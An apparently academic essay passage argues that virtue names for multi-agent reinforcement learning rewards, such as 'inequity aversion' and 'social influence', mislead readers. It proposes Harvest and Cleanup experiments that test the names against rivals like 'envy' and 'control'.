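The agent is averse to certain gaps in a more literal sense than the people it resembles. Nobody gave the people in these experiments a formula to maximise, whereas the training program uses the two weights to shape everything the agent learns. This supports describing the reward as a penalty for gaps, but it doesn't support calling the agent fair.

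Berg and Gigerenzer's objection would not persuade Friedman, who thinks a model need not describe how people decide. But a defender who relies on Friedman's argument must also accept his test of predictive accuracy, so the wrong predictions count against the name.

Teachers, salespeople and bullies may all enjoy influencing others. An agent that blocks a passage to make its neighbour turn round would fit this motive just as well as one that opens a box. The functional version of the defense therefore supports the name "social influence", again without making influence a virtue.

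### A reputation reward that is not a taste for altruism

Some researchers have been careful to say what the name of their reward does not mean. In the 2025 study, Hughes and colleagues wanted to know whether agents that care about their reputation would behave like people in Cleanup. Each agent received points for apples and, at every step, a reputation reward:

−α × max(average cleaning − own cleaning, 0) − β × max(own cleaning − average cleaning, 0)

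This has the same form as the inequity penalty, but it compares how much waste each agent has cleaned instead of how many points it has. The researchers drew α at random between 2.4 and 3.0, and β between 0.16 and 0.20. At the midpoints of these ranges, an agent loses 27 points if it has cleaned 10 units less than the average and 1.8 points if it has cleaned 10 units more.

Hughes and colleagues deny that this reward is a "pure taste for altruism". By the end of training, it is very small compared with the reward from apples. They think it mainly affects learning, by leading the group to try cleaning and discover that it is worthwhile.

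The denial is correct because the reward is never above zero. Cleaning can save an agent from a penalty, but it never earns anything in itself. The size of the reward is weak evidence for the denial, since the reputation penalty could be small because agents keep cleaning to avoid it, just as a well-known speed camera may issue very few fines because it works.

The name "reputation" doesn't seem to fit any better. The researchers base their reward on competitive altruism, the idea that people compete to look more generous than others. But the formula slightly penalises an agent that outdoes its group and doesn't penalise one in a group where nobody cleans, so it favours matching the others over outdoing them. Hughes and colleagues explain the smaller penalty as a dislike of being exploited by free-riders, which is a sensible motive but has little to do with wanting to be admired.

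Unlike most names for rewards, this one has been tested against human behaviour. The researchers compared 120 people with simulated agents, both when players could identify one another and when they could not. Both people and agents cleaned more and earned more when they were identifiable. For the agents, this result was partly built in, because the reputation reward depends on information about who cleaned, and the researchers scrambled that information in the anonymous condition.

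A second, more informative finding is that people and agents both took turns cleaning the river, although they could have divided it into territories. Nothing in the agents' reward specifies turn-taking. The researchers suggest that turn-taking is easier to discover, because an agent in the orchard can see a cleaner leave the river and then notice the apples thinning out. They add that other motives might produce the same behaviour, so they do not claim to have shown that people clean for the sake of their reputation.

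### Labels defined by a formula

A researcher might avoid all these tests by treating the name as a definition. "Inequity aversion" would then mean a reward with this formula, and nothing an agent did could contradict the name. Defenders of this view can point to evolutionary biology, where scientists speak of altruism, selfishness and spite in organisms that have no motives.

Philosophers and biologists have argued over such labels before. In *Gene-juggling*, Midgley (1979) attacked Richard Dawkins's book *The Selfish Gene*, arguing that genes cannot be selfish "any more than atoms can be jealous, elephants abstract or biscuits teleological". Dawkins (1981) replied in *In Defence of Selfish Genes* that biologists define these words by behaviour. An entity is altruistic if it improves another's chances of survival at the expense of its own, and selfish if it does the opposite. By that definition,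 an oak tree would be altruistic if it grew fewer leaves than was best for it and so left more light for the saplings around it. Dawkins thought that philosophers, of all people, should know that scientists may redefine words for technical purposes, as physicists do when they say that some particles have "charm".

Dawkins has the better case about what he meant, since he defines his term early in the book and says that the definition does not concern motives. *Misunderstanding Richard Dawkins* points out that even Andrew Brown, who usually sympathises with Midgley, thought she had got the theory badly wrong.

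Midgley (1983), in *Selfish Genes and Social Darwinism*, apologised for her tone and restated her objection, now asking whether the definition was a good one. She argues that a technical sense should be part of the word's ordinary meaning. "Selfish" is ordinarily about motives, so a sense that leaves motives out falls outside that meaning, and biologists could have written "self-preserving" or "competitive" instead. "Charm" does no harm in physics because nobody could think a sentence about charmed particles was about charming people. But sentences about selfish genes also make sense when "selfish" has its ordinary meaning, and readers will tend to take them that way however often the writer repeats the definition.

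Dawkins had come close to conceding this for some cases. He says that if he wrote about a selfish elephant, he would have to keep stating which sense he meant, because elephants might really have feelings like our own selfishness. He thought he could safely call genes selfish because nobody could seriously believe that genes have such feelings.

Virtue names for rewards are more like "selfish" in "selfish gene" than "charm" in "charm quark", because readers can easily take them literally. "The kind agent left its neighbour an apple" reads as an ordinary sentence about kindness. The risk of confusion is greater with language models because people talk to them and ask them for advice. A user who hears that developers trained a model for empathy is unlikely to think of a formula.

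"Social influence" passes Midgley's test because its technical sense lies within the ordinary one, which covers both good and bad influence. "Inequity aversion" passes only partly, because the reward penalises fair differences as well as unfair ones.

Another problem with using biology as a precedent is that Dawkins's definitions refer to what a behaviour does to others. If the oak's missing leaves made no difference to the saplings, a biologist who had called the tree altruistic would be wrong. But an agent trained on the inequity aversion reward keeps that label whatever it does to others, because the reward formula defines the name. If we followed the biologists and went by effects, we would call an agent spiteful when it gives up a point to take 50 from another and gains nothing later, whatever its designers had named the reward.

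Behaviour can't refute a label of this sort, but the label is also no basis for predictions, so calling a reward "inequity aversion" gives no reason to conclude that the agent will treat others fairly. Researchers can still use the name, as long as they base their expectations on the formula and on experiments.

Even a pure label can be more or less useful. Friedman compares one part of a theory to a filing system, and asks whether its categories are clearly defined and help us find what we want. "Social influence" covers the rewards of both villagers and werewolves in Zhang and colleagues' games, and "inequity aversion" covers agents penalized only for earning less than others and agents penalized only for earning more. Both labels are clearly defined, but anyone looking for agents that are safe to harvest beside would have to check each agent filed under them.

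Researchers in this field don't seem to want the names of rewards to be mere labels. Hughes and colleagues explain that "intrinsic motivation" normally refers to any interpretable addition to an agent's reward. It is mathematically the same as reward shaping, the practice of adding rewards to guide learning, but researchers interpret it as something inside the agent, which they couldn't do if the name were only a label.

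A writer can also slide from one version to another, using the name in its everyday sense to explain why a reward is interesting and retreating to the formula when somebody objects. Midgley similarly accused Dawkins of calling his language metaphorical when challenged and then going on as before. She didn't object to metaphors in science if writers first drop the parts that don't apply. Biologists, for instance, speak of mechanisms but have dropped the idea that a mechanism needs a maker. For a reward named after a virtue, writers would have to drop the expectation of good conduct, which is usually what made the name attractive.

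### When real virtues misfire

The remaining reply, which is open to every version except the pure label, is that human virtues go wrong too, and an artificial agent shouldn't have to do better. An honest person may tell a violent husband where his wife is staying, and a generous person may buy an alcoholic another drink, but we don't conclude that honesty and generosity are misnamed.

The as-if defense should not survive when the name predicts the wrong behaviour. A name need not guarantee good results, but a virtue that misfires is different from a reward that reinforces harm. A generous person who learns that the money was spent on drink has a reason to stop giving it. Some agents misfire in this way, such as those of Mohamed and colleagues that saw too little of the map and reacted to inequality that did not exist.

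Better information would not help in the other cases. If an agent that is 50 points behind could predict exactly how many points the leader would lose from its shot, it would still have no reason to hold back, because a larger loss raises its reward until the two are level. An influencer gets the same reward for blocking the passage however many apples it predicts its neighbour will miss.

The formula rewards an agent as much for fining a careful harvester as for fining a greedy one. Some people would say that justice includes a readiness to bring down those who have taken too much, so fining the greedy harvester shows a virtue, however unpleasant. They may well be right, but that would not excuse the same fine on a careful harvester.

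## How can a name for a reward be tested, and what could replace it?

Researchers can test a reward's name by comparing it with a less flattering one in a game where the two names imply different behaviour. For example, they could test "inequity aversion" against "envy" in a version of Harvest where one agent is ahead by luck and another is ahead because it overharvests. No published study appears to have run this test on trained agents. Whatever the result, it would be better to give the penalty for being behind and the penalty for being ahead separate names.

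### From a name to a forecast

Psychologists faced a similar problem when they asked whether chimpanzees have a theory of mind, the ability to attribute goals, knowledge and beliefs to others. *Apply rich psychological terms in AI with care* (Shevlin and Halina, 2019) explains that a chimpanzee could pass the usual tests by following a rule about behaviour, such as "others go to the container where they saw the food put in". Psychologists therefore designed tasks in which an animal following such a rule would choose differently from one that attributes mental states. An artificial network called ToMnet later passed some of the traditional tests after training only on the behaviour of other agents. Psychologists would say that it reads behaviour rather than minds, so passing those tests does not justify saying that it has a theory of mind.

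A similar test for the name of a reward has four steps:

1. Before training, write down which acts the name leads us to expect, and which acts the rival does.
2. Find or build a game in which the two lists differ.
3. Train agents with the reward formula unchanged, using the published weights and a range of others.
4. Count how often each expectation comes true across many training runs, group sizes and weights.

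Writing the expectations down first matters because a word like "fair" can be made to fit almost any result afterwards. Box Trapped would fail at the second step, since a kind agent and one that tries to affect others would both open the box.

Psychologists use the term "construct validity" for how well a test measures what it is named for. *pAI/MSc* (2026), a paper on machine learning research, cites a 2025 study of construct validity in language model benchmarks and notes that the study's press release listed unclear definitions, weak methods and misleading conclusions as problems.

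Changing an agent's partners also helps. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, point out that the same behaviour could come from a desire to help, harm or manipulate. They tried to infer from behaviour how much weight each agent gives to others' rewards. In random three-player games, their best method had an error of 0.024 with observations of the agents in four different groups and 0.352 with observations from only one group, on a scale where random guessing scores 1.

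Their model gives each agent a single weight for everybody else's rewards, but an inequity-averse agent's weight depends on who is ahead. With a penalty of α = 5 for being behind and β = 0.05 for being ahead, a point for its only partner is worth −0.83 of its own points if the partner is ahead and +0.05 if the partner is behind. A test of "inequity aversion" therefore has to vary who is ahead as well as who is playing.

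Ghasemi and Crowley (2025), in *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning*, set a higher standard for calling an agent virtuous. They treat a virtue as a fairly stable habit and propose checking whether it persists when the agent's partners or incentives change. They have not yet tried this on trained agents. They also list social influence rewards among the effective methods for social learning without asking whether those rewards would pass this test.

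### Luck and greed in Harvest

Suppose researchers train an agent in Harvest with the weights 5 and 0.05, then put it in a group with four agents that follow fixed scripts. One scripted agent is greedy and eats the last apples in each patch. Another is lucky. It harvests carefully, but the program gives it random bonus points that keep its score equal to the greedy agent's. Both are 10 points ahead of the trained agent, and the other two are level with it. (Smoothed rewards can differ this much if they fade slowly enough.)

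If the trained agent is averse to inequity in the ordinary sense, it should fine the greedy agent but not the lucky one, whereas an envious agent should fine both equally often. Under the formula, fining either one raises the trained agent's reward by about 7.3, so "envy" describes the formula better.

The researchers would need several precautions:

- **Equal targets.** Both leaders should be equally close and in view, with colours that change at random between episodes.
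- **First shots only.** A hit leaves its target 39 points behind the shooter, and the formula then favours shooting the other leader, whichever that is.
- **A check on eyesight.** The researchers should train a second agent that earns points only for hitting the greedy one. If even this agent cannot tell the leaders apart, an even split of fines means nothing.
- **A comparison without the penalty.** Fining a greedy agent may protect apples, so agents rewarded only for apples might learn to do it too.

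The agent's earlier partners also matter, because most leaders in ordinary Harvest may be overharvesters. An agent could learn there to fine anyone who strips a patch and keep doing so in the test. The researchers should therefore train other agents in groups that include lucky leaders. If those agents fine both kinds of leader equally, the habit came from the training partners, not the formula.

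One training run would not be enough, because an agent might settle on one leader by chance. If agents have no preference, each run is equally likely to favour either leader, and the chance that 15 or more of 20 runs favour the greedy one is about 2 per cent. A 10-10 split would be weaker evidence, since the true share of runs that favour the greedy leader could still be anywhere from about 27 to 73 per cent.

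A shooter also falls a point behind every bystander, so the same shot gains less in a larger group. The gain is 7.3 in a group of five, 2.8 in a group of seven and 0.6 in a group of nine. In a group of ten, the agent would lose slightly by firing.

### Inequity, inequality or envy?

An agent that fines both leaders might still dislike gaps of every kind, which would make it averse to inequality rather than inequity. *Other-regarding preferences and altruistic punishment* (Hetzer and Sornette, 2009) simulates inequality-averse agents, which compare only payoffs, and inequity-averse agents, which also consider what each player contributed. By these definitions, Hughes and colleagues' formula is inequality aversion.

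Varying the fine could separate inequality aversion from envy. If a leader is 10 points ahead, a fine of 11 leaves the two agents level, because the shooter also loses a point. A fine of 50 puts the shooter 39 points ahead. An agent that dislikes inequality should use only the smaller fine, whereas an envious one should use both. Under the formula, the shooter gains 7.75 from the small fine and 7.26 from the large one, so the formula again rewards what we would expect from envy.

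| What the trained agent does | Name that the result supports |
|---|---|
| Fines the greedy leader far more than the lucky one, whatever its training partners | Inequity aversion |
| Fines both leaders, but only if this narrows the gap | Inequality aversion |
| Fines both leaders, even if this widens the gap | Envy |
| Fines poorer agents as often as richer ones | Spite, or unfinished learning |
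| Fines nobody | None of these |

An agent with only the penalty for being ahead should fine nobody, so researchers would have to test the penalty's name another way, such as by letting the agent give points to a poorer one.

### Studies that come close

Hetzer and Sornette's simulations build on experiments in which people played a game like Fehr and Schmidt's, with a common fund and punishment. Punishers spent roughly 0.2 units for every unit by which their own contribution exceeded the target's. Envy would explain this pattern as well as a response to unfair conduct would, because a player who contributed 10 units less was also exactly 10 units richer.

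*Merit and Justice* describes an experiment in which winnings depended only on luck. Subjects guessed a number between 0 and 100 and won a dollar if they were within 10 of the number a computer drew. After ten rounds, they could pay 10 cents for each dollar they removed from another subject's winnings. Bonus points in Harvest would be a similar windfall. In *Human punishment is not primarily motivated by inequality*, people did not reliably punish inequality that harmed no one, so an agent that fined a lucky leader as often as a greedy one would be a poor model of people.

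*Investigating Prosocial Behavior Theory in LLM Agents under Policy-Induced Inequities* (2025) tested language models as judges. In each of 60 rounds, one virtual player divided $30 with another. The judge could accept the division and receive $10, or pay part of that $10 to cancel the divider's earnings. Several models punished unequal divisions, though Qwen-2.5 rarely did. The paper interprets the punishment as enforcement of fairness norms.

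However, a divider who keeps $25 is $15 richer than the judge, so an envious judge would also have a reason to punish. Paying the judge $40 would make it richer than both players. It could then still punish out of concern for the player who got $5, but not out of envy.

### A second button for the influence reward

A reward named "social influence" could also be described as "control over others' choices". Researchers would need to test only the friendlier reading of the name, that the agent uses its influence to help.

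Box Trapped would need only a small change. In half the episodes, the neighbour would start inside the box and the influencer could let it out, and in the other half, the neighbour would start outside and the influencer could lock it in. The researchers would have to adjust the layouts until both acts changed the neighbour's behaviour by the same number of bits, since the influencer might otherwise prefer one just because it has a larger effect.

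An influencer that opened the box but rarely locked it would support the friendlier reading, while one that did both would support "control". Each agent should collect only its own apples, because the task reward would favour opening the box if the neighbour shared its apples with the influencer.

### Wishful mnemonics

In 1976, the AI researcher Drew McDermott criticised "wishful mnemonics", flattering labels such as GOAL and UNDERSTAND for parts of a program. He suggested naming the part G0034 instead and seeing whether the programmer could still convince anyone that it understood something (recounted in LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni, 2026, *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*). McDermott admitted to making the same mistakes, as Ireson-Paine notes in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, a commentary on McDermott's paper of the same title.

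Researchers could turn this advice into a second experiment, with people as the subjects. Three groups would watch the same recordings of an agent and predict what it does next, but the agent would be labelled "G0034" for one group, "inequity-averse" for another and "envious" for the third. If people predicted less accurately with "inequity-averse" than with "G0034", that would suggest the name misleads them.

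Lipton and Steinhardt (2018), in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, write that a suggestive technical term can be a way of "sneaking in connotations without the need to argue for them". Their examples include techniques called "curiosity" and "fear". They also report that fairness researchers have borrowed legal words for simple statistics, which confuses researchers and misinforms policymakers about how easy it is to build ethical requirements into a system.

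Shevlin and Halina add that some psychological terms have moral implications. Calling a machine an "agent" with "intrinsic motivation" may suggest that it has desires or even responsibility, whereas few people will draw moral conclusions from its "memory". Naming a reward after a virtue is a stronger case because the name implies that what it describes is good.

LaCroix and colleagues argue that caveats and scare quotes do not solve the problem. They coined the word "glosslighting" for using a technical term to evoke its familiar meaning while remaining able to deny having meant it. Writers can do this without intending to mislead. One of their examples is a well-known paper whose title says that its method "elicits reasoning", although the text leaves open whether the language model is really reasoning. The example shows that a caveat can be much less prominent than the claim it qualifies,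 but it does not measure how many readers are misled.

### What familiar names are good for

Familiar names are easier to remember than G0034, and they help readers find related work. "Inequity aversion", for example, leads a computer scientist to decades of experiments in economics. Hughes and colleagues drew on that work when they based Take apples and its companion games on the dictator game, and those games showed that the penalty for being behind can be destructive.

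Borrowed words have also been useful. LaCroix and colleagues describe how psychologists' work on reinforcement influenced learning algorithms, which later helped neuroscientists explain dopamine neurons as signalling the difference between expected and actual reward. They credit shared terms such as "reward" and "policy" with making this exchange easier. Lipton and Steinhardt accept suggestive language if writers qualify it properly.

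These are good reasons to borrow names, but the names need not be flattering. The term "policy", for example, doesn't lead anyone to expect a nice agent. "Envy" and "guilt" also come from the study of human behaviour and are as easy to remember as "inequity aversion".

### Choosing a name

The best simple remedy for the inequity formula is to name its parts. *Social Preferences and Cooperation* labels them "envy" and "guilt", so readers can see which penalty applies in every formula. "Behind penalty" and "ahead penalty" would be more accurate, because an agent can be ahead without having done anything to feel guilty about. Either pair would have made it obvious that some of Mohamed and colleagues' "inequity-averse" agents had no penalty for being behind.

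The name "envy" can also mislead, because it sounds too harsh for the player in Fehr and Schmidt's game who contributes a fair share and punishes only the free-rider. But wrongly expecting envy is usually less dangerous than wrongly expecting fairness, because it may lead someone to miss a chance to cooperate rather than to incur a 50-point fine.

A fully neutral name, such as "payoff-gap penalty", avoids both mistakes but hides the difference between the two weights. For the influence reward, adding one word might be enough, because "unsigned influence" would make clear that help and harm count alike.

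Keeping a virtue name and stating its limits could work in a specialist paper if the limits appear next to the name, for example "inequity-averse when all agents start equal". This would work less well for a chatbot, because its users will probably never read the paper. A developer could say that a model was "trained to raise simulated users' mood scores" instead of "trained for empathy". That wording is clumsy, but users can see from it what the training rewarded.

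Lipton and Steinhardt point out that once a suggestive term has a technical meaning, later authors confuse readers whether they keep it or replace it. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* still uses "inequity aversion" for one of its baselines. It describes these agents as comparing rewards from the previous step, whereas Hughes and colleagues used smoothed totals, so the same name can refer to different formulas. New papers could give the old name once, for people who search for it, and then name the reward's parts instead. Lipton and Steinhardt also suggest that survey articles replace human-sounding names with sober ones.

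### A formula that earns its name

Researchers can also keep the name and change the reward. Alamiyan-Harandi and Ramazi (2023), in *Environmental-Impact Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, object that inequity aversion ignores how agents got their rewards. Their method estimates how different an agent's surroundings would be if another agent had been absent. It expresses this impact as a number from 0 to 1 and multiplies the other agent's reward by it before comparing the two agents' rewards.

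Suppose an agent with the weights 5 and 0.05 has 10 points and its only partner has 20. If the partner's impact is 1, the agent counts as 10 points behind, and fining the partner 50 points would raise the agent's reward by about 47. If the partner's impact is 0.25, its 20 points count as only 5, so the agent counts as ahead, and the same fine would lower the agent's reward by about 1.6.

In Harvest, this method could produce the behaviour that "inequity aversion" suggests. It would count an agent's lead in full if the lead came from stripping patches, which changes the surroundings a great deal, and would discount a lead that came from bonus points. Alamiyan-Harandi and Ramazi report that total reward was 54 per cent higher in Cleanup and 39 per cent higher in Harvest than with ordinary inequity aversion, but these totals do not show whom the agents fined.

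But the impact measure records only the size of a change, not whether the change was good, and the influence reward has the same flaw. In Cleanup, an agent that clears the river may have a large impact. If it is also ahead, the method would count its lead in full but discount the lead of a free-rider with little impact. The averse agent would then have more reason to fine the cleaner.

Hetzer and Sornette's definition of inequity would avoid this. Their agents object to being behind only if they have contributed at least as much as the others. If we apply this rule to one partner at a time, an agent that has cleaned 10 units of waste and eaten 5 apples would object to a partner that has cleaned nothing and eaten 20 apples, but not to one that has cleaned 30 units and eaten 20 apples. The designers would have to define contribution for each game, which is easy in Cleanup but harder in Harvest,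 where contributing means leaving apples uneaten.
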